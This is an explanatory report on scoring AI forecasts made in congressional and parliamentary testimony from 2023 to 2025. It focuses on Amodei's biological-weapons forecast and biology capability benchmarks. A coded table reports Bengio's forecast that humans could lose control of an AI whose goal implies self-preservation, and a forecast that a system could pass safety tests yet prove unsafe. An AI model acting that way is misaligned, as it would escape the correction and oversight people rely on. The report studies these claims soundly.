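# Scoring the AI forecasts given in legislative testimony, 2023 to 2025

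## Testimony on AI and how its forecasts are scored

Between 2023 and 2025, committees of the US Congress and, to a lesser extent, the UK Parliament questioned company executives, academics and former employees of AI companies about artificial intelligence (AI). OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and legislators wanted to know whether they needed new laws. Many witnesses answered with forecasts, meaning statements about a future event or ability that later facts can confirm or refute. They told legislators what AI systems would soon be able to do, sometimes how soon, and what damage might follow. Enough time has passed to check many of these statements. Checking them fairly requires some care in deciding what counts as testimony and how to score each statement.

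### What a hearing puts on record

At a committee hearing, legislators take statements from invited witnesses and then question them. Senate committees other than Appropriations generally require written testimony at least a day ahead, according to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress. The witness then summarizes it aloud, senators ask questions, and some send further questions in writing afterwards. The committee must post a transcript or recording of a public hearing within 21 business days, and it usually publishes a printed record later. The House of Representatives works in much the same way. Its transcripts must be verbatim or nearly so, with only technical, grammatical and typographical corrections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015).

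A witness's written and spoken testimony can differ a good deal. On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that his written testimony covered short-term, medium-term and long-term risks. He then spent his opening remarks on the medium-term ones, so anyone who reads only the speech misses his discussion of the other two. The printed record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), contains both versions.

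Printed records also contain a lot that no witness said. The appendix to the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024) reprints an essay by the investor Marc Andreessen, who was not on the panel. At a Senate Homeland Security hearing on 8 March 2023, Senator Ron Johnson read out extracts from a statement by the psychologist Jordan Peterson, who did not appear, including a prediction about the following year. For scoring purposes, testimony means the witnesses' own words: their written and oral statements, their answers at the hearing and their written answers afterwards. Senators' summaries do not qualify, because a paraphrase is a poor substitute for what the witness said. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the July session, described the witnesses' timelines before any of them had spoken.

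Some versions of the text are more reliable than others. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, published a rush transcript of the Judiciary subcommittee's hearing of 16 May 2023 on the same day and advised readers to confirm quotations against the video. Official texts can also be incomplete. The online version of the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has a notice about missing graphics where the witnesses' written statements should be, so a text search finds only what they said aloud.

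In the UK, select committees of the House of Commons take most of this testimony. According to the House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022), anyone may answer a committee's public call for written evidence. The committee then invites some people to give oral evidence, generally prefers to begin with questions rather than opening statements, and publishes a transcript within days. A witness who wants to correct the transcript sends a separate note, which the committee adds as a footnote or a further document.

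The Senate's AI Insight Forums of late 2023 were closed discussions, not hearings, and participants were invited by Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, and three colleagues. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, recounts that the organisers of the eighth forum, on 6 December 2023, asked for statements of up to five pages beforehand. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies the risks of smarter-than-human AI. Such statements can contain forecasts, but no committee took them as testimony and no public transcript records how participants defended them.

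### Who took an oath

Most Senate committees rarely swear in witnesses at hearings on legislation, according to the Congressional Research Service; oaths are more common at investigations and confirmations. Several of the AI hearings were exceptions because of committee custom. Blumenthal told the witnesses on 16 May 2023 that swearing them in was Judiciary's custom, and he did the same on 25 July. Gary Peters, chairing the hearing printed as the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), said that swearing in witnesses was his committee's practice. Amy Klobuchar swore in all five witnesses at the hearing printed as the Senate Rules Committee's *AI and the Future of Our Elections* (2023). The records of the House Science and House Armed Services hearings show no oath before the testimony began.

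UK witnesses usually give evidence unsworn. An 1871 statute, under the heading *Examination of witnesses on oath by the House of Commons*, allows any Commons committee to administer an oath, but according to House of Commons guidance, committees rarely use this power. Lord Campbell had addressed oaths on matters of opinion in the House of Lords on 4 June 1857. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he reported that a select committee thought it "most preposterous" to make a man swear to the truth of a speculative question and wanted to keep oaths for contested facts.

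Under Campbell's distinction, a forecast is an opinion. An oath commits witnesses to saying what they believe, but it does not make the belief correct, so sworn and unsworn forecasts are scored the same way.

The table below lists the main hearings. Besides those already named, it includes the Senate Intelligence Committee's September 2023 hearing (*Open Hearing*, 2024), with the panel list taken from NTD's *Senate Intelligence Committee Hearing on Advancing Intelligence in the Era of AI*. The last two rows come from committee web pages, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025).

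| Date | Committee | Witnesses | Oath |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2023 | Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee | Alexandra Reeve Givens (Center for Democracy and Technology), Suresh Venkatasubramanian (Brown University), Jason Matheny (RAND) | Yes |
| 16 May 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee (transcript by Hendrix) | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM), Gary Marcus (New York University) | Yes |
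| 22 June 2023 | House Science Committee | Jason Matheny (RAND), Shahin Farshchi (Lux Capital), Clement Delangue (Hugging Face), Rumman Chowdhury (Harvard), Dewey Murdick (Center for Security and Emerging Technology) | None recorded |
| 18 July 2023 | House Armed Services Committee, subcommittee | Alexandr Wang (Scale AI), Klon Kitchen (American Enterprise Institute), Haniyeh Mahmoudian (DataRobot) | None recorded |
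| 25 July 2023 | Senate Judiciary Committee, subcommittee | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal), Stuart Russell (University of California, Berkeley) | Yes |
| 19 September 2023 | Senate Intelligence Committee | Benjamin Jensen (CSIS, a think tank), Jeffrey Ding (George Washington University), Yann LeCun (Meta) | Unconfirmed |
| 27 September 2023 | Senate Rules Committee | Steve Simon (Minnesota Secretary of State), Trevor Potter (Campaign Legal Center), Maya Wiley (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights), Neil Chilson (Center for Growth and Opportunity), Ari Cohn (TechFreedom) | Yes |
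| 17 September 2024 | Senate Judiciary Committee, subcommittee | Helen Toner (Center for Security and Emerging Technology), Margaret Mitchell (formerly Google), William Saunders (formerly OpenAI), David Evan Harris (University of California, Berkeley) | Likely, by committee custom |
| 8 May 2025 | Senate Commerce Committee | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Lisa Su (AMD), Michael Intrator (CoreWeave), Brad Smith (Microsoft) | Unconfirmed |

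### From a sentence to a verdict

In an invented example unrelated to AI, an engineer tells a transport committee on 1 March 2024, "I'd say there's a 70 per cent chance that the new bridge will be carrying cars and lorries within two years."

The scorer first extracts the claim, keeping every qualifier and dropping the surrounding advice. The scorer then sets the window, the period within which the event was due, counted from the date of the testimony. The engineer's window closes on 1 March 2026. If a witness gives a range, such as three to five years, the window closes at the later end. The scorer also fixes a resolution criterion, the observable fact that decides whether the forecast came true. For the bridge, the road authority's opening notices for cars and for lorries would be enough.

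Ideally, scorers would write down the criterion for judging a forecast before the outcome is known, but this is impossible with old testimony. They already know roughly what happened and can unintentionally choose a criterion that favors or hurts the witness. Printing the criterion beside the claim only partly solves this problem, but it lets readers object to the choice.

If the witness stated a probability, the scorer records it. "Likely" and "a real risk" stay as words, because converting them into numbers would mean scoring the converter's guess. Then the scorer checks the outcome as it stood on 6 December 2026, the scoring date for every forecast, and gives one of five verdicts:

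- Held: the event happened within the window, as described.
- Held in part: one distinct part of the claim came true in time and another did not. Cars cross the bridge, but the authority bars lorries.
- Failed: the window closed and the event had not happened.
- Open: the window is still running and the event has not happened yet.
- Not scoreable: the wording is too vague to judge. "This bridge will transform the region" has no date, and no fact could refute it.

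These rules apply deadlines strictly. If the bridge opens in May 2026, the engineer's forecast counts as wrong, even though it would have been useful to someone planning a haulage business. When a forecast misses that narrowly, scorers should mention the delay alongside the verdict.

### Capability claims and harm claims

Senator Blumenthal opened the hearing of 16 May 2023 by playing a recording that sounded like him. Voice-cloning software trained on his floor speeches had generated the audio, and ChatGPT had written the words. The recording showed that AI could imitate a senator, but not whether people would use such a voice to defraud others or influence a vote, how often they would do so, or how often they would succeed.

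A capability claim is a forecast that AI systems will be able to do something, while a harm claim is a forecast that damage will occur. One good demonstration can confirm a capability claim, and controlled tests can measure how reliable the ability is. Scoring a harm claim requires counts of incidents or losses, and usually also some estimate of what would have happened without AI, since fraud and election lies occur without it too. Harm also depends on what people choose to do, including people who heard the warning and took precautions. A capability claim can therefore be right even if the harm claim attached to it is wrong. Many sentences in testimony contain both kinds of claim, so the scorer has to split them and give two verdicts.

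### Brier scores and calibration

A verdict ignores how confident the witness was. Where there is a stated probability, the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, takes it into account. It is the squared difference between the probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

Lower scores are better. An engineer who gives a bridge a 0.7 probability of opening on time scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it does and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way. A completely certain forecast scores 0 if right and 1 if wrong. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores.

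Because the score squares the difference between forecast and outcome, and lower scores are better, witnesses get the best expected score by announcing the probability they believe. Suppose the engineer believes the chance is $q$ but announces $p$. The expected score is then $q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$, which is smallest when $p$ equals $q$. If the engineer believes the chance is 0.7, announcing 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, and announcing 0.95 to impress the committee raises it to about 0.27.

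A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they give a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for the other probabilities they use. Calibration is valuable, but a well-calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning has excellent calibration but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

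### What the sample can support

Committees selected these witnesses deliberately. Davis, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, writes that committees may arrange witnesses to best convey the committee's intent, and place celebrity witnesses carefully because they attract coverage. The Congressional Research Service (2026) adds, in a guide to Senate practice, that staff sometimes meet witnesses before a hearing. Party affects the selection too. At the Rules Committee hearing, the Democratic chair introduced three witnesses and the senior Republican introduced the other two. The Peterson statement of March 2023 came out of an open dispute. Johnson accused Peters of blocking a Republican choice, and Peters answered that the name had arrived two business days before the hearing, with a request to appear by video that the committee's rules did not allow. The three people who testified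 that day were there because the majority wanted their views on AI's risks and opportunities heard.

The witnesses are also not independent of one another. Matheny and Altman each appear twice in the table. On the House Science panel, the chairman disclosed that Farshchi's firm had led the latest funding round of Delangue's company. House rules, as the Congressional Research Service described them in 2015, required private witnesses to disclose federal grants and contracts, which would not cover a stake in an AI company.

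The testimony is already a selected sample, and people remember only part of it. Journalists and later witnesses repeat statements that were alarming, included a date, or turned out spectacularly right or wrong. Dull but accurate remarks about procurement are forgotten. Reading whole transcripts helps correct for this, but the forecasts people still argue about in 2026 are the ones they remember.

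The sample is also small. A few dozen claims can show whether a particular statement was right or wrong, but not that any witness, or any camp of witnesses, is well calibrated. If witnesses had made 30 separate forecasts at 70 per cent each, which is far tidier than the material from any hearing, perfect calibration would mean that 21 came true on average, but chance alone would often produce anything from 16 to 26. A group whose "70 per cent" really meant 55 per cent could easily land in that range. This arithmetic also assumes that the forecasts succeed or fail independently, but most forecasts about AI depend on how fast the technology improves, so one surprise about the pace can push many of them towards "held" or "failed" together.

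## How precisely the forecasts were worded

Most forecasts in the hearing record leave out something needed to score them. In a complete forecast, the witness says what will happen or become possible, sets a threshold for how much of it counts, and gives a deadline and a probability. The witness also states any condition the forecast depends on, such as the absence of safeguards.

Conditions are worth tracking because people tend to drop them when they repeat a forecast, which makes the claim stronger than the one the witness made, though an unconditional forecast is no worse than a conditional one.

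### Twelve statements and their gaps

The table below codes twelve statements that four witnesses made at two Senate Judiciary hearings. The written statements from 25 July 2023 come from *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) and *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023), and the spoken ones come from the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record. The last row is from September 2024, and its three-year figure comes from The Decoder's news report on the hearing, *AGI system could be built in as little as three years*. The threshold in that row is the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) takes from OpenAI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

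The coding is lenient. Any phrase that marks a level counts as a threshold, and any word for likelihood, even "could", counts as a probability. The twelve forecasts are not a random sample, since all four witnesses had come to warn senators about where AI was going.

| Statement | Event | Threshold | Latest date | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, written: AI can supply the knowledge missing for a biological attack | Clear | "all the missing pieces" | 3 years | "substantial risk" | No appropriate guardrails |
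| Amodei, spoken opening: the same | Clear | "all the missing pieces" | 3 years | "substantial risk" | None |
| Amodei, answer: biological risks "come" | Unclear | None | 3 years | "likely" | None |
| Amodei, answer: "a really bad time" | Unclear | None | End of 2026 | "some chance", for 2024 only | Nothing restrains what people do with AI |
| Amodei, written: AI contributes to scientific insights | Clear | None ("extraordinary") | 3 years | "may" | None |
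| Amodei, answer: a system passes its safety tests and turns out to be unsafe | Clear | At least once | None | "probably" | None |
| Bengio, written: human-level AI | Clear | Most cognitive tasks | 20 years | "could" | None |
| Bengio, written: superhuman AI | Clear | Most cognitive tasks | None ("a few years") | "significant probability" | None |
| Bengio, written: humans lose control of an AI | Clear | None | None ("as little as a few years") | "could" | The AI's goal implies self-preservation |
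| Bengio, answer: a rogue AI becomes less probable | Clear | None | None | Lower by "maybe a factor of 100" | The right regulation |
| Russell, answer: AI accounts for most US economic output | Clear | More than half | None | None | "if things go as expected" |
| Saunders: AGI | Clear | Most economically valuable work | None ("as little as three years") | "could" | None |

Only one statement, Amodei's written biological forecast, has all five features, and only because "substantial risk" counts as a probability. If the probability has to be a number, none of the twelve qualifies. The only figure in the probability column is Bengio's factor of 100, a ratio with no starting value, so it could mean a fall from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent or from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent.

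Half of the statements have no latest date, though some of those sound as if they do. Saunders's "in as little as three years" gives only the earliest date he thought AGI could arrive, so it would still be true if AGI arrived in 2050. A deadline is easier to set for Bengio's "a few years", because elsewhere in the same testimony he described the shorter timeframe as "say within 5 years", which would run to July 2028. A single bad incident would confirm Amodei's forecast about safety tests, but nothing could ever refute it because it has no deadline.

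Russell added the condition "if things go as expected", so no outcome could prove his forecast wrong. Amodei's condition about guardrails is much better, because someone can check whether a model has them.

### Amodei's biological weapons forecast

The forecast with all five features is also the one that changed most as people repeated it, including Amodei himself.

Amodei based his forecast on a study in which Anthropic worked with biosecurity experts for six months to find out whether AI systems could supply knowledge that an attacker needs but cannot find on Google or in textbooks. According to Amodei, the systems of mid-2023 could fill in some of the difficult steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". He wrote that extrapolating to the systems he expected in two to three years "suggests a substantial risk" that AI would be able to fill in all the missing pieces, if appropriate guardrails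 and mitigations were absent. This could give a much wider range of actors "the technical capability" to conduct a large-scale biological attack.

Amodei called the extrapolation straightforward, but the figures in his testimony give a very wide range. He measured the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the effectiveness of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling roughly every year. The low figures give combined growth of about 5.7 times a year and the high figures 20 times, which compounds to between 32-fold over two years and 8,000-fold over three. Amodei did not state how much growth the missing pieces required. He also described the study only at "a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators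 private briefings on the rest. That was probably wise given the subject, but it means the public record has no list of the missing pieces that could be used to check the word "all".

In his spoken opening he kept the time window, the "substantial risk" and the missing pieces, but left out the guardrails. He had written that more actors would have the technical capability for an attack, but in the hearing he spoke of AI "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". People who only listened therefore heard a stronger forecast than the one he had submitted. The omission may not have been deliberate, since he was condensing six pages into a few minutes and went straight on to ask for a policy response.

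The forecasts became even less precise during questioning. In his opening summary, Senator Blumenthal said that a number of the witnesses put the worst biological dangers two years away, perhaps less. In the second round of questions he turned to superhuman AI and said he thought all three witnesses agreed that it was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Neither Amodei nor Bengio told him outright that he had combined two different forecasts. Amodei, who answered first, said that the biological risks were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years" and that risks from truly autonomous models would take longer, though perhaps not a lot longer. Bengio then said that the timeline was very uncertain and could be a few years or a couple of decades.

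"Likely" seems stronger than "substantial risk". A one-in-five chance of something terrible is a substantial risk, but few people would call it likely. However, Amodei said that the *risks* were likely to come, which could mean only that a danger would probably exist by then. Later, discussing open-source models, he tied the two to three years to "the frontier models", meaning the most advanced ones. Near the end he told Senator Josh Hawley that to focus people's minds on the biological risks he "would really target 2025, 2026", with perhaps some chance of 2024.

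News coverage that week varied in how it worded the forecast. The Washington Times (2023) kept both the "substantial risk" and the two to three years. Fox News opened by saying AI was "just a few years away" from giving bad actors the capacity for attacks, then quoted the spoken forecast in full. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported Amodei's fear that AI could help create bioweapons "in as little as two years", but later gave the timeframe as "two or three years". Bloomberg News' *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) gave no date for the biological warning and opened with AI overtaking human intelligence. The speech did not include the guardrail condition, so reporters who worked from it were unlikely to mention that condition.

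### Three claims and one window

A single verdict on "Amodei's bioweapons prediction" would mix up at least three claims:

- **The knowledge claim:** an AI system without safeguards can supply all the specialist knowledge that an attacker could not otherwise find. Tests of expert knowledge can settle this.
- **The ability claim:** because of such systems, more people become able to mount a large-scale biological attack. This calls for trials that compare what novices manage with and without AI.
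- **The attack claim:** somebody carries out such an attack with AI's help. Only a documented attack would settle this.

The knowledge claim is the core of both prepared versions. Amodei inferred the ability claim from it, cautiously in writing ("could greatly widen") and more firmly aloud. He did not forecast an attack in either version. The attack claim is on the list because many people will take a phrase such as "bioweapons within two years" to predict one, so finding that no attack took place would not refute what Amodei said.

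The claims also differ in how much they require. An AI system could supply every missing fact to someone who still lacks a laboratory, materials and bench experience, and more people could become able to carry out an attack without any of them doing so. An attack that AI made possible is therefore less probable than the spread of ability it depends on. Amodei applied "substantial risk" to the knowledge claim, so the attack claim should get a lower probability than whatever he meant by that phrase.

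It makes more sense to apply the guardrail condition model by model than to read it literally. Anthropic had already added some safeguards by the day of the hearing, so on a literal reading the condition was partly false from the start and a scorer could void the whole forecast. But Amodei warned in the same testimony that bad actors might build their own AI, steal one or repurpose an open-source model, whatever responsible companies did. The forecast can still be scored by asking what each system can do when its safeguards are absent or have been removed.

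Amodei's forecast of two to three years runs from 25 July 2023. Because a range closes at its later end under the scoring rule, the window for the knowledge and ability claims closed on 25 July 2026. Tests published after that date still count if the model they examined existed before it. Someone relying on the phrase "as little as two years" could have judged the forecast wrong in August 2025, almost a year before the window closed. Treating "2025, 2026" as the deadline would extend the window to 31 December 2026, just after the scoring date of 6 December. The July 2026 date is the better choice because Amodei gave two to three years in writing, in his opening and in several answers, and named calendar years only once. The sections on biological weapons cover the test and trial results.

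### What "likely" and "substantial risk" mean to people

In 1951 US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked on the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. He then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

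American intelligence agencies now have a standard scale. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence set it out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually known as ICD 203:

| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
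| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive binds intelligence analysts, not people who testify to Congress. Publishing a scale also doesn't ensure that readers interpret the words as intended. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people statements containing the ICD 203 expressions and asked what numbers the expressions conveyed. Without any guidance, the answers agreed with the official ranges 32 per cent of the time on average. Agreement rose to 66 per cent when the range appeared in brackets right after the words, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". Putting the scale behind a link or in a pop-up note did not help much.

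Harris and Corner (2011), in *Communicating Environmental Risks*, found that people read a higher probability into the same expression when the outcome was more severe. A mass-casualty attack is an extremely severe outcome, so senators may well have inferred a higher probability than Amodei intended.

"Substantial risk" is not on the ICD 203 scale at all. It is an awkward phrase to translate, because "risk" can refer to how probable something is, how bad it would be, or both together. A reader could defend 20 per cent on the grounds that a one-in-five chance of this kind of danger is plainly substantial. Another could defend 70 per cent, since Amodei said "likely" later that afternoon and 70 falls inside the official range for that word. The choice makes a big difference to the Brier score:

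| Reading of "substantial risk" | Score if the claim came true | Score if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |

If the claim came true, the first reading gives Amodei a score of 0.64, seven times worse than the 0.09 he gets on the second. If it did not, the first reading gives him 0.04 and the second 0.49. Anyone who knows the outcome can therefore choose the reading that makes him look better or worse and still quote him accurately. For this reason, the biological forecast gets verdicts on its separate claims and no Brier score.

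### How a Lords committee worded a similar forecast

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee did better on two of the five features. It investigated large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in the second half of 2023. The chair told witnesses at the first public hearing that the inquiry would focus on how these models were likely to develop over the next three years, according to the transcript published by UK Parliament. This set the period in advance, so nobody had to interpret words like "soon" afterwards.

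*Large Language Models and Generative AI*, a House of Lords committee report published in February 2024, used the government's National Risk Register to define "catastrophic" as more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties or an economic cost in the tens of billions of pounds. It concluded that catastrophic risks were "not likely within three years", though it did not rule them out. It treated existential risks separately, concluding that they were "almost certain" not to materialize within three years and "highly likely" not to do so within ten.

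Those words are more specific than "substantial risk", but the committee printed no percentages beside them. British government analysts use the Probability Yardstick, on which "almost certain" means 95 per cent or more and "highly likely" means 80 to 90 per cent. "Not likely" is not one of its terms and could mean anything below an even chance. The committee also worded the threshold inconsistently. In one paragraph it joined deaths, casualties and financial damage with "and/or", while its formal conclusion specifies thousands of UK deaths *and* tens of billions in damage. An AI-assisted cyberattack that cost £12 billion and killed nobody would be catastrophic only under the first wording.

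Even so, the forecast can be scored, and it is useful to compare with Amodei's because the committee considered the same danger. The committee listed a biological or chemical release among the most plausible catastrophic risks and cited evidence that language models could already give some relevant help. It added that an attacker would still need some expertise, the right materials and probably sophisticated facilities. The Lords' forecast was about harm, while Amodei's was mainly about what AI could do, so both could turn out to be right. The Lords' forecast is still open. Because it is a forecast that something will not happen, it could be proved wrong at any time but can't be confirmed until its window ends in February 2027.

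The comparison is a little unfair to witnesses, because someone answering a senator's question can't look up a risk register as a committee with staff and months of evidence can. Amodei's prepared statement is a fairer comparison, since he could have included a percentage when preparing it.

Careful wording did not prevent confusion either. Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* reproduces the Lords debate on the report in November 2024, in which one peer remarked that a "non-zero likelihood" of existential risk "apparently means a remote chance". The peer added that three years of safety was not very reassuring to anyone who hoped to live longer than that.

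### The case for vague wording

Bengio could defend his imprecise wording by saying that he did not know when human-level AI would arrive. He told the subcommittee that "research is impossible to predict", and in writing he gave a range from a few years to a couple of decades. A figure such as 35 per cent by 2028 would have suggested a calculation that nobody had done. He also argued that the possible harm was large enough to justify prudence despite the uncertainty. A legislator doesn't need an exact probability if a precaution is worth taking at any plausible one.

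A phrase like "substantial risk" is precise enough to justify modest precautions, such as funding more safety research. It is less useful for deciding on measures with bigger drawbacks. Amodei recommended mandatory testing of new models and conceded that it might bring "a substantial slowdown in AI development". Whether to accept that slowdown depends a lot on whether the danger has a 1 per cent chance or a 40 per cent chance, and a senator can't tell which from the words "substantial risk".

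A witness who is uncertain can still use numbers by giving a wide range. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, took 888,328 numerical forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament and rounded them into broad bands like those that verbal expressions convey. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate than the originals. The tournament's questions were shorter-term and better defined than anything in the Senate record, so the loss of accuracy may be a different size for testimony. Still, the result suggests that numbers carry real information even on uncertain political questions.

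The other defence is that these were warnings, meant to change what happens. Amodei wrote that being at the frontier of AI put his company in a position to "see ahead and warn about risks". If Congress or the companies act on a warning and the danger recedes, a scorer may mark the witness down for a bad forecast. Vague wording doesn't solve this problem, and it also lets an alarm that was never justified pass for one that people heeded. The Indianapolis Business Journal reported that sceptics suspect talking up AI's potential helps companies sell it, and witnesses can't answer that suspicion with warnings that nobody can score.

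Stating a condition, such as "if appropriate guardrails are not put in place", handles the problem much better. Legislators learn what would avert the danger, and the witness is not wrong if effective guardrails prevent it. Amodei included that clause in his written testimony but left it out when he spoke.

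## Biological weapons: tests of expert knowledge

Amodei's claim about the knowledge an AI system without safeguards could supply rested on an unpublished Anthropic study. He wrote that Anthropic had briefed US officials and private research institutes on the study, "all of whom found our results disquieting". Nobody outside those briefings could check how close the systems of 2023 were to supplying that knowledge. Since then, several organisations have published AI models' test scores alongside those of human experts.

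### Scores against human experts

The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, released in April 2025. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments, and left out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes the recommended format. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a person or model gets credit only for picking every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

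Experts averaged 22.1 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58 per cent, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A system card is a company's published account of how it tested a model.

The scoring rule may make the gap look bigger than it is. Suppose a virologist judges each of six statements correctly 78 per cent of the time, independently. The virologist will get all six right only about 23 per cent of the time, since 0.78⁶ ≈ 0.23. At 91 per cent per statement, the figure is 57 per cent. So a leading model's advantage over an expert on this test could come from a fairly modest advantage on individual statements.

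SecureBio has also built the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers human pathogens of biosecurity concern, and World-Class Biology, which covers research problems that need rare expertise. It ran both on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI published the results in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Reflection ran both tests on 13 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter.

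| Test | Human reference | GPT-6 Astra | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, version 2 | 21.1% (experts, text-only questions) | 57.7% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2, text-only questions) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% (above the expert median) | 65.9% | 61% (Beam) |
| World-Class Biology | 14% (above the mean for PhD biologists) | 61.6% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | 48.4% | No score published |

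The two model columns are not exactly comparable because SecureBio's scores for GPT-6 Astra leave out questions the model refused to answer, while Reflection's scores count refusals as wrong answers.

TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI built, comes closest to Amodei's wording about knowledge missing from Google and textbooks. Scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 procedures they had used in the laboratory, and had to change several steps if a procedure came from a publication. They then wrote three questions about each procedure, in which a realistic mistake makes the experiment fail. Twelve other experts took the test to provide the human scores. GPT-6 Astra beat the 80th-percentile expert even with its refusals counted against it, and its score adjusted for refusals was 63.5 per cent.

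Anthropic and OpenAI released these two models in September 2026, a few weeks after the window for Amodei's forecast closed, so older models matter more in judging it. In July 2025 OpenAI published test results in the system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks. On 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio, every model tested beat the average human score of 40 per cent, including GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024. On another unpublished set, about know-how usually picked up by working in the field, every model beat the 80th-percentile PhD expert (63 per cent), but none reached the 80 per cent that experts achieved by consensus.

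Models did less well on other tests that summer. When OpenAI asked models to find the errors in common laboratory protocols and answer in their own words, all of them did worse than the median expert. SecureBio also gave ChatGPT agent 15 VCT questions that OpenAI's earlier model o3 usually got wrong, although at least one human expert had answered each correctly. ChatGPT agent got them wrong too, so in mid-2025 human experts could still answer some specialist questions that this model could not.

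### What a written test leaves out

A written test measures whether a model can answer correctly once somebody has asked the right question, and the VCT also lists the possible answers. A novice using a model would have to work out what to ask and recognise a wrong answer without a marking scheme.

Wrong answers are still common. Anthropic had specialists probe a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual refusals, and they documented scaling errors of an order of magnitude and figures that turned out to be guesses. The model also offered optimistic plans, which it readily revised when challenged. Users who didn't know how to challenge it caught fewer of the errors and carried the rest forward. This is a serious limitation for this forecast, which is about people who lack that expertise. The biology specialists gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4 for how much it helped, a level defined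 as saving an expert meaningful time and filling gaps in neighbouring fields.

In 2025, seven outside experts similarly rated ChatGPT agent about level with a specialist on knowledge questions, but judged that some of its mistakes could have set a semi-experienced person back by months.

Written tests also don't measure manual skill or access to equipment and materials, though the controlled trials with novices cover some of this. A score of 58 per cent doesn't show which questions matter. An attacker might need none of the answers in the other 42 per cent, or might need one of them.

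### Safeguards adopted as a precaution

AI companies have also made decisions that people cite as confirmation of Amodei's warning. They are weaker evidence than the scores.

William Saunders, the former OpenAI employee, made an early statement about a particular model when he testified in September 2024, a few days after OpenAI announced o1. He called o1 the first system to show "steps towards biological weapons risk", because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. He was describing an existing model, so this is not a forecast and gets no verdict. It is also a much smaller claim than Amodei's, since experts already have much of the specialist knowledge. Saunders gave the committee no test results to support it.

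In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic requires these protections for models that can "significantly assist" people with a basic science or engineering background in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed them, though it had been able to rule this out for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky".

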